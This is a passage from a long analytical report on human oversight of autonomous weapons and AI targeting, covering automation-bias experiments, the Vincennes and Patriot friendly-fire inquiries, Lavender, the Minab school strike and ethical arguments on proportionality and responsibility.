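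These results are evidence that advice can influence a judgement like the one proportionality requires, even among people trained to make such judgements. They are weaker evidence that people place special trust in machines, because the human adviser had about the same effect. Asking the question three times may also have caused some of the changes, since repetition invites people to reconsider. No group answered again without advice, so the size of that effect is unknown. The results suggest that replacing a persuasive machine with a persuasive officer might leave the operator's judgement just as open to influence. Tossell and colleagues recommend that an advisory system present the competing values together, so that the latest recommendation does not dominate.

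### How many weapons one operator can supervise

Operators who check every recommendation properly can only check so many. A simple formula from robotics estimates how many weapons one person can supervise:

*N* = *U* / *A* + 1

*U* is how long a weapon can operate unattended, and *A* is how long it then needs attention. If a weapon can operate for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with nine other weapons in the meantime, so *N* is 10. If it needs 60 seconds, *N* is 4.

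The formula assumes identical weapons that need attention in turn, and an operator who switches between them instantly and never rests. Ten weapons that need 20 seconds each fill a 200-second cycle, leaving no time for a radio call or for recalling what the next weapon was doing. If that recall takes 5 seconds per weapon, the attention time becomes 25 seconds and *N* falls to 8. The formula also assumes that a weapon can wait for its turn without causing harm.

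Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel who redirected simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. The results suggested that operators begin to perform badly once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

The table applies that limit to the formula. It also includes a case in which all the weapons need attention at once and the operator has 75 seconds, as with the slow aircraft approaching the base.

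| Attention per weapon | Formula | At most 70% busy | All at once, 75 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 91 | 63 | 37 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 60 seconds | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An operator who needs 20 seconds per decision can therefore supervise ten weapons according to the formula, but only three if they all need a decision at once. The other seven hold fire under approval control but attack without any check under veto control. A designer who plans for the average workload will miss this drop from ten weapons to three, which an enemy can cause deliberately by attacking with many missiles at once.

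The formula also gives a higher capacity when operators check less carefully. An operator who approves each request in 2 seconds appears able to supervise 91 weapons, so a manufacturer could advertise a high capacity that depends on reflexive approval. The attention time should come from a test in which operators still catch planted errors. Cummings warned in 2004 that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, especially when time is short. If so, a crew under pressure may shorten its checks without anyone deciding that it should.

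### Ways to reduce automation bias

The obvious remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. The paper is about software agents in general, but a weapon's screen can easily be changed to show the machine's judgement second.

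However, participants in both the drone and aircraft tasks answered for themselves before seeing the advice, and in the drone task they still gave way to random advice in most disagreements. They might have given way even more often without answering first, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither measured the benefit of answering first. A recorded first answer is still useful because it lets an investigator see afterwards which decisions the machine changed.

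Enforced delay has some support from research on a civilian task, planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which interventions that made people think more analytically reduced excessive trust in AI. For decisions about lethal force, they suggest either requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request. Neither has yet been tested for targeting, and neither suits the fast missile, which leaves the operator about 6 seconds in all.

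In the drone task, the robot said at the start that it could be wrong, but this warning had little effect. Descriptions of how well tested the adviser was did influence the cadets in the aircraft task. Neither experiment tested a confidence figure for each target that is higher when the software is more likely to be right, which a weapon's screen would more plausibly show. Unlike a general warning, such a figure could help operators decide which recommendations to doubt.

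A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation such as "hostile because of speed and heading" may therefore persuade an operator without helping them check the machine's output.

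Making the software more accurate can worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of wrongful attacks may still fall if the software improves enough, but the operator then catches a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. A designer who assumes a fixed catch rate will therefore overestimate the weapon's safety.

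Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They propose adding deliberate points of friction, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating staff. These precautions are reasonable but still need to be tested with weapon crews.

Most of the remedies also take time. If recording a first judgement and checking the picture raise the attention needed per weapon from 20 seconds to 30, the formula gives a limit of seven weapons per operator instead of ten. An army that adds these steps without reducing the number of weapons per operator may just get hurried first judgements. Training individuals won't fix this, and Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel can be following standard procedures when they trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

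### What people say about AI and autonomous weapons

Survey answers about these systems depend heavily on the question, so a pollster who asked only one could report either enthusiasm or fear. In the nine-country survey, 73 per cent agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 62 per cent found it exciting, but 43 per cent called it dangerous and 36 per cent sinister.

Words that seem close in meaning can also divide people differently. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed:

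| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| Is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| Is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| Is more accurate than humans, on balance | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were more worried than the public about danger but much less likely to call AI sinister. They apparently saw it as a useful tool that can fail. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

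Surveys about weapons themselves show similar effects. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, about three in five adults across 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans' opposition depended on the circumstances. They were more supportive of developing such weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

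These answers may be consistent, since someone can oppose machines that hunt people and still want a battery to shoot down missiles faster than an operator could approve each shot. To help choose an allocation rule, a survey would have to describe the target, the time available, the people at risk on both sides and what happens if the operator says nothing. Even then, it could show only what people find acceptable, not whether the operator would catch a mistake.

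People's attitudes to AI may also be a poor guide to how they act. Among those who received wrong advice in the easier rounds of the aircraft task, views of AI did not significantly predict who followed the advice. Commanders might therefore gain little from using a questionnaire to select sceptical operators.

### From volunteers to weapon crews

The participants' decisions could not kill anyone. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. Real danger might make operators more careful, or it might lead them to accept whatever answer the machine offers. Mary Cummings, the missile researcher and a former US Navy fighter pilot, takes the more pessimistic view in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She cites research in which people in combat roles under time pressure failed to weigh all the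 relevant information. She adds that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. The experiments partly support her, because they show how easily an operator's judgement can shift at the last moment. But they do not test planners, who also receive advice from software and may accept it just as readily, without using their extra time to check it.

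The participants also differ from the people who would operate the weapons. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and mid-career officers. Experience could help such people recognise a bad recommendation, but it could equally have taught them that the system is nearly always right.

Most participants worked alone, too. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that a military targeting process can involve hundreds of people over months. Colleagues may catch an error that one person would miss, or each may assume that somebody else has checked. An experiment with one volunteer and one adviser cannot show which of these happens more often. Schraagen also cites a warning that almost any system can look good in a demonstration if the conditions are ideal. The same warning applies to a new screen that works well in a quiet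 laboratory.

Short experiments also cannot show how skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The cadets' aircraft survey took a median of 12 minutes, and even the three-month study with advisers tested moral influence through a single written dilemma at the end.

The low failure rate of a good system is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Wrong advice was common in the aircraft task, but Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check less when errors are rare. The cadets' 8.3 per cent could therefore be too low for a crew whose system has been right all month.

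## Weapons in service and the inquiries into their failures

On warships and in air-defence batteries now in service, the allocation rule usually consists of modes the crew can select and rules it can store. Tests show whether these settings work as designed, while accident inquiries show how they work when a real crew believes it is under attack. The best inquiries compare the machine's recordings with what people remember seeing.

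### Modes and stored rules

Aegis, the US Navy's main ship-defence system, links a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four modes for it in *Army of None* (2018):

| Mode | What happens before a launch |
|---|---|
| Manual | The crew carries out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | The software prepares the shot, and a human decides whether to fire |
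| Auto SM | The software does more of the work, but a human must still act before launch |
| Auto-Special | The software fires at any track that fits its stored rules, unless a human stops it |

The first three modes leave the launch decision to a human, and the last gives the human veto control. The names can mislead, because a ship in "Auto SM" still cannot fire by itself. A separate fire-inhibit switch blocks every launch in any mode, much like the stop command that Arkin's governor needs.

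Aegis crews also store if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists several from the cruiser USS Vincennes on the day it shot down an airliner. One of them read roughly:

```
if the track is unknown
and it is at least 30 nautical miles away
and it is flying at 55,000 feet or higher
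and its speed is between 1,150 and 2,200 knots
        -> label it "assumed enemy"
```

Other rules made the system query aircraft transponders every minute and alert the crew to aircraft approaching within certain distances. The published rules only label tracks and draw attention to them. A human with a key had to launch any missile, and only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for him, could authorise the launch. One of the ship's two close-in guns was broken. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not shoot until the crew released it.

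Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, offers a simpler choice between semi-automatic and automatic operation, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington research centre. In semi-automatic mode the crew orders each engagement. In automatic mode the software can carry an engagement through to launch unless the crew intervenes.

Sources disagree about whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can fire without a human operator. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, where its software treats anyone who enters as an enemy. It can ask for a password and, if the person doesn't give one, sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or shoot. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University reported that either a soldier or the robot, in a fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. A Samsung spokesman told *Popular Science*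 in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically, which fits the description by Firlej and Taeihagh. Both accounts could be right if the manufacturer built an automatic mode and the army disabled it. South Korea keeps the project secret, so outsiders can't inspect the software or count the guns in service.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 6.47 GMT an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. Seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing all 290 people aboard.

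Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with the crew's testimony. Distances here are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, taking off | Aircraft of unknown type from Iran, assumed hostile |
| 6.50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, civilian-type transponder code | Military code, possible F-14 fighter |
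| 6.51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing | F-14, to be shot down at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 6.53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, climbing | By the end of this minute, descending and speeding up |
| 6.54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, climbing | Still descending; the captain turns the firing key |

The F-14 label came from a badly designed display. An aircraft's transponder answers radar queries with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The tapes held only a Mode III code for the Airbus, but the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the Airbus on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker followed the aircraft, but the zone from which his readout collected codes stayed at the airport until somebody moved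 it by hand, so he was probably reading the transponder of a military aircraft on the ground.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time. Only small readouts at the consoles showed it, and they showed the aircraft climbing. A petty officer kept breaking into the ship's internal circuit to report that it was descending, and the officer the captain relied on for air defence passed this on without checking his own readout. The investigators thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance, which really was falling, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who have already decided what is happening distort new information to fit.

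The crew trusted one another over a machine that was right, which is nearly the reverse of the automation bias in the laboratory experiments. Some people doubted the F-14 label. One officer aboard the Vincennes said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged him. A sailor aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, identified the aircraft as a pilgrim flight and recalled reporting this, but his superior did not recall hearing it.

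The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and for much of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. The ship had broadcast repeated warnings, but the messages did not make clear to pilots which aircraft they were for. The airliner's crew, busy with take-off, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency.

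During the launch procedure, operators at two consoles pressed buttons in the wrong order, and the system repeatedly displayed "SELECT WEAPON" instead of proceeding. The steps tested whether the operators knew the procedure but gave nobody a reason to reconsider the target. A designer who adds steps to slow an operator down should make at least one of them show evidence about the target, such as its altitude over the last minute.

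The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

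Crowe has a point, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian-type codes and followed civilian routes, so even correct data would have left the captain in doubt. But his argument also shows how much depended on the starting label. Local orders told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The stored rule in Aegis was much narrower and treated aircraft as hostile only if they flew unlike any civilian aircraft. An airliner at 13,500 feet and about 380 knots did not come close to meeting it. Crist said he would have the order corrected.

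The reviewers also recommended changes to the displays and the team. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and to separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, particularly ones that arrive just before the captain fires. Fogarty recommended that the air-defence officer stop also acting as a radio talker. Crist suggested that the Navy test how stress affects crews.

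Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy disciplined no one, and Carlucci ordered Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. The Navy later funded a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress.

### Patriot and allied aircraft in 2003

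Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, nine of them against ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot shot down aircraft that its software had misclassified. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide.

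The F/A-18 case shows how a weapon system's mode can change the effect of an order. According to Scharre, a commander told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough for it to fire. Under approval control, the same order would have been a precaution.

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each track. But the war involved nine attacking missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

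Other safeguards also failed. The coded system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Data links were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", without data from other radars. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew believed it was an enemy battery.

The crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch a wrong label. Officers had trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for following aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the warnings did not reach training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the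 software's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Defense Science Board members recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. They also recommended repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley's team likewise wanted soldiers to make the real firing decisions, and it wanted crews to have more expertise. Expertise matters at least as much as control over firing. A crew that has less than 10 seconds, a wrong label and no other source of information will probably let the same attack go ahead whether its role is to approve or to veto.

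The Army rewrote much of the software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, where a larger team could see more of the air picture. It tested both in 2006. Hawley reports that shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The test crews had not been trained well enough, so the trial could not fairly measure what the new centre added. Army evaluators concluded that operators now needed more training to use the software than the training standard provided, but the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. Ten years later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, was evaluating another version of Patriot, still meant to improve identification.

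Hawley's criticism is unusually credible because he worked for the Army and blamed his own profession too. But he reconstructed the causes after the accidents. His account explains how those causes were connected but does not establish how many accidents better training alone would have prevented.

### Target lists in Gaza

Aegis and Patriot crews decide about objects already on their screens, while decision-support systems work earlier, proposing whom or what to attack. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of one such system, Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings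 to attack.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Confirming that targets were men would catch very few mistakes about membership, since most of the people wrongly marked would also be men.

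The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack is lawful. The dispute is partly about what to call the system, because a database that ranks people can do much of what the officers described. It is also about how long analysts spent on each name, which is a question of fact. The 20-second figure comes from an officer's recollection, and the military described what its rules require. Logs of how long analysts looked at each name, and how many they rejected, could settle that question, but the military has not released them.

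### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The details below come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News. Other outlets repeated these officials' accounts, so their articles add little evidence.

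The officials agree most clearly that the main targeting database was wrong. It still listed the school's site, once part of a military compound, as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and children's play markings. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

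The evidence about AI is weaker. Staff at US Central Command used Maven, software made by Palantir, to combine intelligence and prepare targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports the officials' view that some staff relied on it heavily and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven helped reduce work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the site.

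None of this establishes that AI selected the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and the head of Central Command has said that humans made the final decision about what to attack. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These might have caught the error, but only if they had access to the analysts' notes or a recent image.

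The case also exposes a weakness in the if-then rules. A fixed site that staff have identified in advance fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for planned attacks, under which a human only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The site at Minab had changed years before, but nobody had updated the record. An engineer could make the software show the date of the latest image and withhold the approval button if the image is older than a set limit. The *New York Times* reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery, which any sensible limit would have excluded.

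Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns the attack as a whole and would not depend on whether a person or a program had made the mistake.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike. The most common form of such autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which an operator flies a small attack drone by video and marks a target. Software then follows the marked shape and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link.

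Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive because an operator selected the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses contact 500 metres from its target. It has 20 seconds left, long enough for a civilian car to drive up. The software may also lose the marked vehicle behind a tree and pick up a different one.

Researchers outside the companies have documented that Ukrainian forces use this technology. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS reported that it raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study drew on people who build and use the drones, so the figures are estimates from interested sources. They also measure whether drones reached their targets, not whether operators had marked the right ones. Auterion, an American software company, announced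 in 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, which is evidence of demand but not of performance.

Claims about drones that choose their own targets are much harder to check. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without an operator. Video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program selected the target, so an outsider would need the drone's logs to tell. The public evidence up to late 2026 supports the narrower claim that drones complete attacks on targets people have marked. It does not show how often software selects a target, or how often terminal guidance steers a drone into the wrong vehicle.

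### What accident records leave out

The two Patriot shootings were 18 per cent of US Patriot engagements in the war, but only about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, so Patriot can look dangerous or very safe depending on the measure. A designer most needs to know how often crews saw a wrong label and stopped the attack, which neither figure measures. Stopping an attack this way usually leads to no inquiry, so accident reports cannot show what share of mistakes operators catch, even if every report is accurate.

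According to the Department of Defense inquiry into the Vincennes, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the accident. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, so crews had good reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military. On 8 June, a US warship challenged a British Airways flight and told it to turn. The flight obeyed and nearly collided with another airliner. The near miss led to a formal protest and an American apology, and it was a better warning about the challenge procedure than the 148 challenges to aircraft other than airliners.

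Other evidence is secret or missing. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Censors deleted names and identification criteria from the Vincennes report. Its investigators could not extract the records from the command displays, so they had to rely on the captain's memory of what he was looking at.

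The people who do supply evidence often have something to protect. The US military investigated its own crew in 1988 and concluded that Iran bore much of the blame. Palantir and the drone companies want to sell software, and anonymous officials may want to blame a machine, a rival office or a budget cut. Statements that damage the speaker's side deserve more weight, so Hawley's report is more persuasive than a manufacturer's assurance. An anonymous officer's admission is harder to weigh because outsiders cannot check how much the officer saw.

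The Vincennes and F/A-18 incidents are also too little evidence to judge approval control or automatic fire. The two crews faced different threats with different equipment, and nobody can rerun either incident in the other mode. Senator Kelly's proposed repository would help more, because it would include near misses as well as accidents. To calculate how many wrong labels crews catch, armies would also have to record how many the crews saw, including those they noticed only afterwards.

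## Whether moral judgement and responsibility can be written into code

Even if armies recorded every wrong label and every attack a crew stopped, the records would not show how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge can justify, or who should answer for a death nobody intended. Some philosophers and lawyers think these questions rule out full delegation to software, however well it performs. Some of their arguments also count against letting software decide when to ask a human.

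### Deaths and military advantage

The argument against coding the proportionality test, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, has three premises:

1. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.
2. Software can compare them only if somebody supplies an exchange rate between them or a fixed limit on deaths.
3. The law supplies neither.

Any such number in the code is therefore a moral choice that somebody made before the attack and without seeing it. A designer might try to avoid choosing by training the software on commanders' past decisions. The software would then copy whatever trade-offs those commanders had made, and nobody could easily tell what they were.

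The choice can also hide in a setting that looks purely technical. Suppose that the air-defence battery has to act alone on an aircraft that is hostile with probability *p*. If a wrongful shot costs *W* and a missed attacker costs *M*, firing has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

An inspector can work backwards from a battery's firing threshold to the moral judgement it implies. A battery that fires at 80 per cent confidence treats a wrongful shot as 4 times as bad as a missed attacker. At 95 per cent the ratio is 19, and at 99 per cent it is 99. A programmer who picks 95 per cent because it is a familiar figure in statistics has, probably without noticing, decided how much worse it is to shoot down a planeload of passengers than to miss an attacker.

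The best reply is that commanders already use numbers. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in July 2003 that US commanders in the Iraq war needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham said their army had at one stage allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military says it assesses each target individually. A number in a program can at least be inspected. A lawyer can compare it with the number in another program, and a court can ask who chose it. Both are harder when an officer relies on an unspoken sense of what a bridge is worth.

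Comparison is also possible without a common unit. Judges compare injuries with years in prison, and anyone can see that destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry is excessive. Software could block attacks that are excessive on any reasonable view and pass the rest to a human.

This is a good reply, but it supports less than it seems to. The American figure determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians can be excessive if the target is worth almost nothing, so a program that permits every strike under the limit would permit some unlawful ones. Sending cases upwards may not change much, since Gordon reported that commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and got approval for all of them. A target's value also changes, while the number in the code stays the same. A bridge that the enemy needs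 tonight may be worthless to both sides tomorrow, after the enemy has retreated.

Limits for single attacks also fail to cap the total. Under a ceiling of 0.5 expected civilian deaths per attack, a program would allow 200 attacks at 0.3 each, which together would be expected to kill about 60 civilians. A commander reading the week's reports might stop and reconsider, but a program that checks each attack separately would not. Outsiders can inspect such numbers only if the army publishes them, which armies rarely do during a war.

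Bellaby (2021) points out in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that a programmer has to choose a moral theory before choosing numbers. Suppose that destroying a rocket launcher would probably kill two children and save 50 people in a town. A utilitarian program, which adds up gains and losses, would attack. A Kantian program, built on absolute prohibitions, might not. One based on the philosopher W. D. Ross would start from a duty not to harm and check whether a stronger duty overrides it. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, defends the traditional principles of just war as a guide for autonomous weapons, but finds no agreement in the literature that they are the right ones.

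### Who answers for a wrongful death

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless somebody can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a weapon that learns cannot, because they could not predict its choice and may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly.
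3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine cannot, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, whom adults do not fully control and who are not fully responsible for their actions. Other writers call the problem the responsibility gap.

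Sparrow had in mind machines with much more independence than a Patriot battery. Bellaby thinks that foreseeable weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because even a learning system only carries out what people built it to do, so its owners are responsible for every death. But the more the system extrapolates from its training, the less its owners can predict or control what it does, and blame falls on people who could not have prevented the harm. Bellaby considers that reason enough not to use it. A machine that could reflect on its instructions and reject them might be responsible for itself, but no army could rely on it.

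Supporters of these weapons usually answer with command responsibility, the doctrine under which the law punishes commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing. The doctrine fits badly because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, which a machine cannot do. A simpler and more useful principle is that commanders are to blame for wrongful attacks they should have expected when they chose to use a weapon. Suppose tests show that a drone often mislabels civilian lorries. A commander who has read the report and still sends the drone to a busy road is to blame for the wrongful attacks that result, just as a driver who sets out with brakes known to fail is to blame for a crash.

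That covers harm the commander could foresee. For harm the commander could not foresee, some designers ask the user to accept responsibility in advance, as the responsibility advisor does by having the user type a name before the mission. A signature can create some obligations, such as a duty to report, to help the victims or to pay compensation, but it cannot create blame, which depends on what the person knew and could have done. It is good evidence of both when an officer has seen honest test results and is free to refuse the mission, and much weaker evidence when a conscript has clicked through ten screens.

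Designers' duties fill more of the responsibility gap than Sparrow allowed. A warning that the weapon "may misidentify targets" does not excuse a company that could have measured how often and didn't. Responsibility is still hard to assign in practice because many people share the fault. Trainers and developers both contributed to the Patriot shootings in 2003, for example, and it would be hard to say that either group killed the airmen.

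In the remaining cases, nobody could have foreseen the harm. Sparrow's demand for somebody to blame looks too strong here, because it would also rule out a rifle that explodes through an undetectable flaw. Human control doesn't guarantee that anyone is blamed either. The Navy disciplined no one after the Vincennes shot down the airliner on its captain's order. In 1996 the United States agreed in a settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. States can also compensate families for a machine's mistakes, but compensation doesn't identify anyone who acted wrongly, which is what Sparrow thinks the victims are owed.

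### Killing without understanding

The objections so far would be much weaker if the software made very few mistakes, but the dignity argument would not. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which grew out of a meeting with experts including Sparrow, reports the view that how a person dies matters, as well as whether they die. On this argument, respect for people requires anyone who kills them to understand that a human life is at stake and to be able to decide against killing. Software cannot understand this, and if the decision is fully delegated to it, nobody else considers the person at the moment of choice. The killing therefore wrongs its victim, even if the victim is a combatant and the attack is lawful.

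The ICRC connects the dignity argument with the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers dispute whether the clause binds states by itself or only guides them. But it does give the argument some basis in law, because it means that an act isn't allowed just because no treaty forbids it.

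The argument applies fully to weapons that target people, but not to a battery that shoots down unmanned missiles. A battery that fires on a crewed bomber is a harder case, because it aims at the aircraft but kills the crew. The ICRC accepts that the same concerns could limit weapons aimed at objects if people inside those objects might be killed.

Critics reply that existing weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery officer who shells a ridge does not know who is behind it. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which US drone crews attack people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to militants, without knowing their names. A human makes the decision, but it is a decision about a type of person. The critics ask why, if those killings are acceptable, it is worse for software to match the pattern.

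Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that some existing practices are wrong too, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them. They can also answer that the artillery officer, unlike the software, knows that there are probably people behind the ridge and decides to kill them. But a commander who sends a drone to attack soldiers on a particular road for the next ten minutes also knows that people are probably there and decides to kill them. The dignity argument then depends on how closely the human decision is connected to the death. The ICRC also asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of an attack. Closeness is a matter of degree, and the argument does not include a threshold for cases between ten minutes on one road, which is close, and a month across a province, which is not.

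Anyone who rejects full delegation to machines on grounds of dignity should also reject some attacks that a human has approved. An analyst who approves an attack after spending 20 seconds checking that the target is a man has hardly considered the target's life.

### Soldiers compared with machines

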